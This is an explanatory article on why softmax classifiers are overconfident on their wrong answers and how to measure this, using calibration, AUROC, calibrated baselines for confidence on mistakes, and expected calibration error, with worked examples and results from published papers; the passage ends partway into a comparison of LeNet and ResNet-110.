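# Overconfidence of softmax classifiers on their own wrong answers, and how to measure it

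## What a softmax classifier reports, and what overconfidence means

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might take a photograph and pick one of a thousand object names. Most such networks end in a function called the softmax, which turns the network's internal scores into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. People often read these numbers as probabilities, so they take 0.98 on "cat" to mean a 98% chance that the photograph shows a cat. A classifier is overconfident when the numbers it gives its chosen classes are higher, on average, than the share of those choices that are right.

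People use a classifier's confidence to make decisions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease and should pass control to human doctors when its confidence is low. Under this rule, doctors would not review a wrong diagnosis that the network made with high confidence.

### From an input to a confidence

The network first computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For class k out of K classes, with logits z:

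softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the largest output, and the confidence is that largest output. Suppose a network sorts photographs into three classes and computes the logits 6, 2 and 0 for one of them:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 403.4 | 0.980 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

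The predicted class is "cat" and the confidence is about 0.98. The outputs depend only on the gaps between logits, so the logits 106, 102 and 100 would give the same outputs. Halving the original logits to 3, 1 and 0 lowers the confidence to 0.84, and doubling them to 12, 4 and 0 raises it to 0.9997. The order of the classes is the same in all three cases, so a network's confidence can rise a lot without any of its answers changing.

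The outputs add up to 1 because the last step divides by their sum. Bridle chose the function in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, one of the 1989 papers that gave the softmax its name, because outputs must be positive and sum to one to be interpreted as a probability distribution. These requirements concern only the form of the numbers, so a network with random weights meets them as well as a trained one. So does a network that is right only half the time when its confidence is 0.98. Checking whether 0.98 matches the frequency of correct answers requires comparing many answers with their labels.

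The same division sets a minimum for the confidence. If K numbers add up to 1, their average is 1/K, and the largest can't be below the average. The confidence therefore lies between 0.5 and 1 with 2 classes, and between 0.01 and 1 with 100 classes. A confidence of 0.6 is close to the minimum with 2 classes, since the other class gets 0.4. With 100 classes it is sixty times the minimum, and the other 99 classes get about 0.004 each on average. If the numbers are good probabilities, an answer with confidence 0.6 is right 60% of the time in both cases, but the 2-class network gives its answer only slightly more probability than the alternative, while the 100-class network gives most of the alternatives very little.

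Running a classifier repeatedly on the same input doesn't test its confidence. Standard networks are deterministic, as *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes, so a photograph that gets 0.98 once gets 0.98 every time. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that training, however, starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different networks. These can disagree on individual inputs, but someone with only one of them can't see the disagreement.

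### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues define this formally. Write Y for the recorded label, Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means that

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every value of p

A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs that get confidence p, the share of right answers is p. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. The definition is about groups of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Confidence is continuous, and hardly any two inputs have exactly the same value, so practical measures such as the expected calibration error (ECE) pool inputs with similar confidence.

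A stricter definition of calibration covers the whole softmax vector. Wang (2023) compares the two definitions in *Calibration in Deep Learning*. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for rabbit on a set of photographs. The weaker definition requires only that 60% of them be cats. The stricter one also requires that 30% be dogs and 10% be rabbits. A network could meet only the weaker definition, for example if all the photographs that aren't cats were rabbits. Confidence is only the top number, so the weaker definition is the relevant one for overconfidence.

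Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, measure the gap at each confidence level p by subtracting the classifier's actual accuracy at that level from p. A positive gap means the classifier is overconfident at that level. If its answers at confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.1. The same classifier can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another.

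Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. Suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier assigns each a probability of 0.5 for every input. It is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Why overconfidence needs an explanation

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called the cross-entropy. This is the average, over the training examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. In the example above, the loss is about 0.02 if the label is "cat", 4.02 if it is "dog" and 6.02 if it is "rabbit", so a confident mistake gives roughly two hundred times the loss of a confident right answer.

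This loss penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low. Suppose a kind of photograph shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog otherwise. A network that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. Assigning 0.98 raises the expected loss to 1.19, because the slightly lower loss on the cats doesn't make up for the much higher loss on the dogs. Assigning 0.5 also raises it, to 0.69.

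Let q be the true class probabilities for some input and p the network's outputs. The expected loss of p exceeds that of q by the sum over classes of q_k log(q_k / p_k). Because log x is never more than x − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only if p equals q. This holds for each input, so among all possible functions, the one that gives every input its true class probabilities has the lowest NLL. A classifier that outputs these probabilities is calibrated, since it is right 80% of the time on inputs whose most likely class has a true probability of 0.8.

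*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for two classes, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs afterwards could lower its expected loss. Suppose that events with a predicted probability of 0.9 happen 80% of the time. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would then cut the expected loss on those inputs from about 0.54 to 0.50. Adjusting an overconfident network's probabilities in this way would therefore lower its expected loss on new data, which raises the question of why training didn't already do so.

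A classifier can be miscalibrated partly because training never searches over all possible functions. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which for two classes is a softmax on logits that are weighted sums of the input. In their example, the input is a single number, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for one class and between −1 and 3 for the other. The true probability of each class is 0.5 where the classes overlap and 0 or 1 elsewhere. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. Even its best fit is overconfident inside the overlap, where the curve moves away from 0.5 although the true probability doesn't, and underconfident just outside it.

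The other part is that training minimises the loss on a finite sample. Bai and colleagues removed the first problem by generating the data from a logistic model, so that the model they trained could represent the right answer. They let the number of examples n and the number of input features d grow together, with n much larger than d, and proved that logistic regression is overconfident at every level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. A simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 features showed the same pattern. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They also constructed a different output function that leads to underconfidence at some levels, so overconfidence isn't inevitable. But even a simple model that hasn't memorised its training data can be overconfident, and more data per feature reduces the overconfidence.

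### Two claims that share a name

People use "overconfident" for two findings. The first is that a classifier's average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Bai and colleagues cite an example from Guo and colleagues, in which a WideResNet network had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but only 72% of its answers were right. This finding concerns all the answers together, and a classifier with such a gap cannot be calibrated.

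The other finding is that classifiers make some mistakes with high confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that the network EfficientNet misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83.14% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 87.63%. These two mistakes don't show that EfficientNet is miscalibrated. Even a well-calibrated network is wrong on about 15 in every 100 of the answers it gives with around 85% confidence, so examples like these can be found for it too.

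A calibrated classifier can make a lot of confident mistakes. Suppose one labels 10,000 photographs, 6,000 of them at confidence 0.99, 3,000 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.6:

| Confidence | Photographs | Mistakes if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 400 |

The classifier's average confidence and its accuracy are both 92.4%, yet 360 of its 760 mistakes, nearly half, have a confidence of 0.9 or more. High confidence on mistakes is evidence of overconfidence only when there is more of it than a calibrated classifier would show, so statistics of confidence on mistakes need a baseline.

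A classifier can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose half of its answers have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but the classifier is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

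A classifier ought to be unsure about an input for two broad reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, when the input is ambiguous or the labels are noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land on heads or tails, and studying coins won't help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it.

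Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give the example of a classifier trained to read handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, while a picture of clothing should produce epistemic uncertainty, because the training data contained no clothes. A softmax can express the uncertainty about the scrawl, since minimizing the NLL pushes its outputs towards a split if similar scrawls in the training data had both labels. Training puts no such pressure on the outputs for clothes, and they must still add up to 1 over the ten digits because the softmax has no "none of these" option.

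As a rule of thumb, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, adds that measuring something new about each input changes the problem and can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. For example, a second photograph from another angle might distinguish two objects that look identical in the first.

The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not fully settled. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the two words for more than two things, and that they confuse a model's uncertainty with its accuracy, even though a model can be very sure and wrong. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a case where the definitions contradict each other. Suppose the data have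 narrowed the candidates down to two models, one certain of class A and the other certain of class B. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models are still plausible. The distinction is still a rough guide to why an answer might be wrong, but a number labelled "epistemic" needs a definition with it.

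A single confidence value doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input, such as a scrawl, or from too little training data. An output of 0.5 might come from either, and an output of 0.98 might be badly wrong for either reason. If someone accepts the confident answers and passes the doubtful ones to a person, confidence has to fall in both cases, because that person would never see a confident mistake. When the input is ambiguous, the person can look for further evidence, such as another scan or test, before anyone acts on what is close to a guess. When the input is unfamiliar to the network, the person may know what the network never learned.

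## Confidence on mistakes across images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how confident classifiers are when they are wrong. For each of nine tasks, they trained a network, ran it on held-out test inputs, and compared its confidence on right answers with its confidence on mistakes.

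Three of the tasks used images: MNIST (handwritten digits), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The other six used text. One network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, three classified newsgroup posts or Reuters news stories by subject, and two tagged each word of a text with its part of speech.

| Task | Network | Classes | Test error (%) | Mean confidence on mistakes (%) | AUROC (%) |
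|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three layers of 256 units | 10 | 1.69 | 86 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 10 | 4.96 | 80 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | 100 | 20.7 | 66 | 87 |
| IMDB reviews | Linear, on averaged word vectors | 2 | 11.9 | 74 | 82 |
| 15 Newsgroups | Linear, on word vectors | 15 | 7.31 | 53 | 89 |
| Reuters 6 | One layer, on word counts | 6 | 2.53 | 77 | 89 |
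| Reuters 40 | One layer, on word counts | 40 | 7.55 | 62 | 91 |
| Word tags, Wall Street Journal | Three-layer recurrent network | 45 | 3.68 | 71 | 96 |
| Word tags, Twitter | Two-layer network | 25 | 12.59 | 69 | 89 |

The digit network made the fewest mistakes, about 169 on 10,000 digits, and was the most confident on them, with an average of 86%. The newsgroup classifier had the lowest average, 53%, but the lowest possible confidence with 15 classes is about 7%. With two classes it is 50%, so the IMDB classifier's 74% is about halfway up the possible range. The tasks differ in their data, networks and numbers of classes, so we can't tell from the table which of these raises confidence on mistakes.

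Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a speech recogniser, but they didn't split its outputs into right and wrong. A transcript can be partly right, with one wrong sound or many.

### Ranking right answers above mistakes

The last column of the table measures a different property, how well confidence separates right answers from mistakes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two mistakes have 0.7 and 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the right answer has higher confidence in four, lower confidence in one and equal confidence in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from mistakes, and 1 means that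 every right answer has higher confidence than every mistake.

To draw the curve in the name, one lowers a confidence threshold from 1 to 0 and plots, at each value, the share of right answers above it against the share of mistakes above it. The area under the curve equals the probability just described.

All nine networks had an AUROC well above 0.5, from 0.82 on film reviews to 0.97 on digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel drew two conclusions, though people often quote only the first. The first is that the softmax output is misleading when read on its own as a degree of confidence, since misclassified digits got 86% on average. The second is that right answers still tend to have higher confidence than mistakes, so ranking answers by confidence is a surprisingly good way to find the mistakes. Both can be true because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the right digits mostly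 get 99.9% and the wrong ones mostly get 86%, the ranking is excellent, even if 86% is a poor estimate of the chance of being right.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Suppose that, at some threshold, it catches 90% of the digit network's 169 mistakes and flags 5% of its 9,831 right answers. It would then flag 152 mistakes and about 490 right answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are mistakes, averaged over lenient and strict thresholds. For detecting mistakes, it was 48% on MNIST, 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. A random ranking would have scored 1.7%, 5% and 21%.

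### Inputs that belong to no class

The same paper also reports confidence on inputs unlike the training data. Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary test input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Printed letters | 92 | 85 |
| MNIST | Random noise (Gaussian) | 91 | 90 |
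| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise (Gaussian) | 77 | 88 |
| IMDB reviews | Product reviews | 62 | 95 |
| 15 Newsgroups | Five other newsgroups | 65 | 75 |
| Wall Street Journal tags | Weblogs | 93 | 61 |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 52 | 100 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 64 | 85 |

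Confidence was sometimes higher on these inputs than on the network's own mistakes. The CIFAR-100 network's average confidence was 77% on random noise and 66% on its mistakes. The newsgroup classifier's was 65% on posts about subjects absent from its training data and 53% on its mistakes. The weblog result is less serious than it looks, because words in a weblog still have parts of speech, and the tagger may have labeled most of them correctly.

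The speech recogniser's confidence had to be adjusted before it was useful. The recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments, and a speech sound only occasionally. Hendrycks and Gimpel removed the blank's logit before applying the softmax, which made it easier to tell normal speech from abnormal speech. Pearce and colleagues summarise this paper and an independent one from 2019 as both finding that softmax confidence detects mistakes and unfamiliar inputs reasonably well, with room for improvement.

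### The median, the mean and how far to trust them

The 2016 table gives the mean confidence on mistakes, which doesn't show how much confidence varies from one mistake to another. Two classifiers might both have a mean of 0.75, one with confidence 0.75 on every mistake and the other with 0.5 on half its mistakes and nearly 1 on the rest. A hospital that accepts every answer above 0.9 without review would accept none of the first classifier's mistakes and half of the second's. The median and upper quantiles describe confidence on mistakes better than the mean does.

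To compute the median, keep only the mistakes, sort them by confidence and take the middle one, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. The following made-up test set of 1,000 predictions will serve for the rest of this section:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 120 mistakes, 50 have a confidence of 0.55, 30 have 0.80 and 40 have 0.99. In order of confidence, the 60th and 61st both have 0.80, so the median is 0.80. The mean is (50 × 0.55 + 30 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.99) / 120, which is 0.76. The 90th percentile is 0.99, since the most confident third of the mistakes all have that value.

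Softmax confidences are usually skewed, with most values near 1 and a minority far lower. The low values pull the mean down but hardly affect the median. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, gives the median confidence of three image networks over all their test inputs, including both right and wrong answers. It was above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on CIFAR-100. These medians alone don't show overconfidence, although the paper presents them as a sign of it. A network that is right on 95% of its inputs could be justified in giving more than half of them a confidence near 1.

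Confidences on mistakes can cluster at both ends of their range, which makes the median less stable than the mean. If the example had 21 more mistakes at 0.55, the median would drop from 0.80 to 0.55, but the mean only from 0.76 to 0.73. It makes sense to look at both, and at a histogram if there is one.

A good classifier makes few mistakes, so these statistics rest on small samples even when the test set is large. Each mistake has an even chance of falling below the true median (the one we would get from an endless supply of test inputs), so the number below it varies like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 120 tosses, the number of heads is between 49 and 71 about 96% of the time. This gives a margin of error for the median: with about 96% confidence, it lies between the 49th and 72nd mistakes in the sorted list, which in the example means between 0.55 and 0.80. With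 only 12 mistakes, the same confidence level requires the range from the 3rd to the 10th, which is most of the list.

*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) tests PARSeq, a network that reads words in photographs. PARSeq's average confidence on misread words is 0.895 when both the words and their letter combinations are common, and 0.933 when both are rare. The first average comes from only about 12 mistakes, because PARSeq misread just 3.5% of the 347 common words, and the second comes from about 70. The confidence for a word is an average over its letters, so a misread word with one wrong letter gets a high value partly because the network gave high confidence to the other letters, which it read correctly.

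Margins of this kind cover only the luck of which inputs are in the test set, not the differences between training runs.

### How confident a calibrated classifier would be

To judge whether a median of 0.80 on mistakes is too high, we need the number of mistakes that a calibrated classifier would make at each confidence, as in the earlier example of 10,000 photographs. Each prediction with confidence p counts as 1 − p of an expected mistake, and adding these up over the test set gives:

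| Confidence | Predictions | Expected mistakes | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 73 | 120 |

The calibrated baseline is the distribution of confidence over these 73 expected mistakes. More than half of them have confidence 0.55, so the baseline median is 0.55. The baseline mean is (45 × 0.55 + 20 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.99) / 73, or 0.67. The actual median (0.80) and mean (0.76) are both higher.

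The rows of the table are more informative than either summary. At 0.99 confidence there are 40 mistakes where a calibrated classifier would make 8, give or take 3, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. At 0.55 there are 50 mistakes instead of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median is weaker evidence because its margin of error extends down to the baseline value of 0.55.

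In general, for a test set with confidences p_1 to p_N:

expected mistakes = Σ (1 − p_i)

baseline mean = Σ p_i (1 − p_i) / Σ (1 − p_i)

The baseline median is the confidence at which the running total of 1 − p_i, added up from the least confident prediction upwards, reaches half the expected number of mistakes. Calculating this baseline doesn't require labels, which are needed only to identify the actual mistakes.

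A little algebra turns the second formula into one that needs just two numbers, the mean and the variance of the confidences over the whole test set:

baseline mean = mean confidence − variance / (1 − mean confidence)

In the example, the mean confidence is 0.927 and the variance is 0.019, so the baseline mean is 0.927 − 0.019/0.073, or 0.67 again. Because a variance is never negative, the baseline mean is never above the mean confidence. A calibrated classifier's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so its mean confidence on mistakes can equal its accuracy but not exceed it, apart from sampling error.

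In the 2016 table, the digit network had an accuracy of 98.3% and a mean confidence on mistakes of 86%. The corresponding figures were 79.3% and 66% for CIFAR-100, and 88.1% and 74% for the film reviews. The mean confidence on mistakes is below the accuracy in all nine tasks, so none of these means is high enough by itself to rule out a calibrated classifier. The AUROCs show that confidence varied from input to input, so the true baselines for a calibrated classifier must have been lower than the accuracies, but we would need the variances to calculate how much lower. The table supports the warning that high confidence doesn't make a particular answer right, but it doesn't establish that the networks were miscalibrated.

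### A calibrated classifier that can't rank its answers

In the extreme case, a classifier gives the same confidence for every input, like the one in the introduction that always gave 0.5. If such a classifier is right 88% of the time and always gives 0.88, it is calibrated, but its median and mean confidence on mistakes are both 0.88. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right answer and a mistake is a tie.

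The classifier tested on the set of 1,000 is also right 88% of the time. Its median confidence on mistakes is lower, at 0.80, but it is the overconfident one of the two. Someone who compared only the medians would pick the wrong classifier as overconfident.

It is also the more useful of the two for finding mistakes. The 880 right answers and 120 mistakes form 105,600 pairs. The 760 right answers at 0.99 rank above the 80 mistakes at lower confidence and tie with the other 40. The 70 right answers at 0.80 rank above 50 mistakes and tie with 30, and the 50 at 0.55 tie with 50. Counting each tie as half, the right answer ranks higher in 81,800 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.77. A calibrated classifier with the same confidences would have an AUROC of about 0.89. The difference comes mostly from the 40 mistakes at 0.99, which tie with the most confident right answers.

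Recalibration would not close this gap. Suppose we replace each confidence level with the accuracy found at that level, so that 0.99 becomes 0.95, 0.80 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 becomes 0.50. The classifier is now calibrated on this test set, and its median confidence on mistakes drops to 0.70. But the order of the answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.77, and a third of the mistakes still have the highest confidence, which is now 0.95.

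The AUROC over all predictions can also overstate how well confidence separates right from wrong answers among the most confident predictions. The 800 predictions at 0.99 all have the same confidence, so the AUROC among them is 0.5. Real networks don't produce such exact ties, but *RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting misclassified inputs, found a similar pattern. The AUROC of every method tested fell as the minimum confidence for including a prediction rose.

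Some language models give nearly constant confidence when they state it in words instead of computing it with a softmax. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about pictures, under 19 conditions of image quality. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all of them. A constant confidence can be calibrated at only one level of accuracy, and in very low light the model was badly miscalibrated, with 22% accuracy and a stated confidence of 0.87. In most conditions the AUROC of the stated confidence was near 0.5, while a confidence measured inside the model for the same answers reached 0.82 to 0.99. *MedGuards* (2026), which uses language models to look for errors in medical text, reports a similar result for its first checking model, whose average stated confidence was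 96.4 out of 100 on wrong cases and 96.2 on right ones.

### What the gap between confidence and accuracy implies

Papers often report mean confidence and accuracy but nothing about mistakes separately. An identity connects the two. Let a be the accuracy and e = 1 − a the error rate. Let r be the mean confidence on right answers and w the mean confidence on mistakes. The overall mean confidence is a weighted average of r and w:

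mean confidence = a × r + e × w

Subtracting a from both sides gives

mean confidence − a = e × w − a × (1 − r)

The term 1 − r is the mean shortfall, the average amount by which confidence on right answers falls below 1. The gap rises with confidence on mistakes and falls with the shortfall on right answers. In the test set of 1,000, mistakes add 0.12 × 0.759, or 0.091, and the shortfall subtracts 0.88 × 0.050, or 0.044. The result is 0.047, which equals mean confidence minus accuracy (0.927 − 0.88). The gap is also the number of excess mistakes per prediction, since the classifier made 120 mistakes where its confidences implied 73.

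For the classifier that always gives 0.88, both parts are 0.1056 and the gap is zero. Its high confidence on mistakes exactly offsets its shortfall from full confidence on right answers. A statistic about mistakes alone therefore can't show whether a classifier is overconfident, because it leaves out the right answers, which are most of the data.

The shortfall can't be negative, so w, the mean confidence on mistakes, is at least the gap divided by the error rate. The WideResNet from the introduction had 87% confidence and 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so its mean confidence on mistakes was at least 0.15/0.28, or about 0.54.

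The bound is tighter when the error rate is low. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and reports a mean confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 0.924 on 1,000 held-out images. The gap is 0.057 and the error rate is 0.076, so the mean confidence on the 76 mistakes was at least about 0.75. If the mean confidence on right answers was 0.99, the mean on mistakes was about 0.87. Gogulapati also reports that the confidences had a standard deviation of 0.074, so the calibrated baseline is 0.981 − 0.074²/0.019, or about 0.69. Even the lowest mean confidence on mistakes that the identity allows is above this baseline. A calibrated network with a mean confidence of 0.981 would make about 19 mistakes in 1,000 images, and this one made four times as many.

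### What later papers report

Published papers, including those from 2025 and 2026, rarely report medians or quantiles of confidence on mistakes. Some give a histogram or a count above some threshold, and more give averages. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, built a database of 6,466 network designs, each tested under many kinds of attack and image damage. It stores the accuracy and average confidences for each test, but a median can't be calculated from averages.

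Counts of mistakes at high confidence are the next best thing to quantiles. *CropCop* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts photographs of plants into 120 classes of health and disease. The version that runs on small devices made 82 mistakes with a confidence above 0.95. Of these, 18 were above 0.99 and none was above 0.999. Comparing these counts with the calibrated baseline also requires the number of right answers in the same range. If the classifier made 5,000 predictions above 0.95, with an average confidence of 0.98, a calibrated classifier would make 100 mistakes among them, so 82 would not indicate overconfidence.

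Gogulapati reports how the mistakes rank by confidence, but not their confidence values. The network made 708 mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Of these, 8 were among the 5,000 most confident predictions, and 425, more than half, were among the 1,000 least confident. The AUROC was 92.3%, close to the 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on the same test images ten years earlier with a different network. Gogulapati trained only one network, so the small difference is not meaningful.

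Some networks' mistakes are closer to their right answers. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) averaged the softmax outputs of the right answers in each class, then measured each prediction's distance from the average for its predicted class. They used training images, with a small convolutional network for MNIST and a vision transformer, a newer and much larger type of image network, for CIFAR-10. The transformer gave about 197 right answers for each mistake overall, and 536 for each mistake among predictions within a distance of 0.05. These ratios imply roughly 250 mistakes, about 90 of them within that distance. More than a third of the transformer's mistakes therefore had a confidence within 0.05 of the average for right answers in the predicted class. For the MNIST network, about a tenth of mistakes were that close. Networks make few mistakes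 on their training images, and those few may not be typical, so the shares could differ on new images.

Histograms and scatter plots show how confidence is distributed, but readers can only estimate numbers from them. A plot in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) shows high confidence for both mistakes and right answers, which makes the two hard to separate. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) shows a less extreme pattern in a plot of a retinal scan classifier's confidence against the probability it gave the correct class. A noticeable group of mistakes has confidence between about 0.5 and 0.8, with less than 0.3 on the correct class. This group looks similar in the training, validation and test data, so overfitting late in training is probably not the only cause.

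The most striking figures usually come from single images. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows an 8 that a standard network classified as a 6 with 99.95% confidence. *Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (2025) shows ten random images that both a standard network and the paper's own method got wrong. According to the paper, the standard network was overconfident on most of them. It gave nearly 100% to "car mirror" for a photograph labelled "spider web" that had a car mirror in the background. Ten images are too few to estimate a quantile reliably, and because the mirror was in the picture, this error may reflect a problem with the label more than with the network.

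In speech recognition, a later paper does what Hendrycks and Gimpel left out. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) uses Whisper, a speech recogniser that writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has its own softmax confidence, and the paper marks it right or wrong by checking it against the true transcript. The paper calls a token overconfident if it is wrong and has a confidence of at least 0.7. Even a calibrated recogniser would produce some of these tokens, so a count of them should be compared with the number expected under calibration.

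*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) recalibrates each classifier on separate data before searching for confident mistakes, so that the ones it finds are not simply a result of poor calibration.

For language models, measured confidence on wrong answers depends on how confidence is measured and which answers count as wrong. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied several confidence measures to the same kind of wrong answers and got a different distribution from each. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) plotted the stated confidence of every wrong answer from six companies' models. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated number, 120 (72%) were at 80 or more out of 100, which the paper calls confidently wrong, and only 15 were below 50. After a provisional review of the scoring, fewer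 answers counted as wrong, and the confidently wrong share fell to about half.

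## An old and a newer image network compared: calibration error and temperature scaling

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy for two image networks, LeNet (5 layers, designed in 1998) and ResNet-110 (110 layers, designed in 2016). Both learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then classified 10,000 test photographs. ResNet-110 was right on 72% of them and LeNet on 55%. But LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while ResNet-110's was far above its own.

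This surprised Guo and colleagues, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. Both network designs are now old, but researchers still use the measures from this comparison and temperature scaling, the remedy that came with it.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots a classifier's accuracy against its confidence. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into bins of equal width (Guo and colleagues used 15), and each test prediction goes into the bin that contains its confidence. A bin's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are right, and its confidence is the average confidence of those predictions. The diagram has a bar for each bin, with the accuracy as its height.

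If the classifier is calibrated, the bars end near the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Bars that end below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars that end above it indicate underconfidence. (Wang's survey gives these two the wrong way round.)

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest distance in any bin. For N predictions, of which n_m fall into bin m:

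ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

MCE = the largest |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

With ten bins, the made-up test set of 1,000 predictions from the previous section fills three of them:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
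| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.047 and the MCE is 0.10. A reliability diagram would show the three gaps but not the number of predictions in each bin, so the bin with the largest gap would stand out even though it contributes less than a quarter of the ECE. It helps to draw a histogram of the confidences next to the diagram, as Guo and colleagues did.

Here the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy (0.927 − 0.88), because every bin is overconfident. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the ECE is larger than that difference. For example, the classifier from the introduction was right on 80% of the answers it gave with 0.9 confidence and 70% of those it gave with 0.6. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.10.

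The two networks had these results on CIFAR-100:

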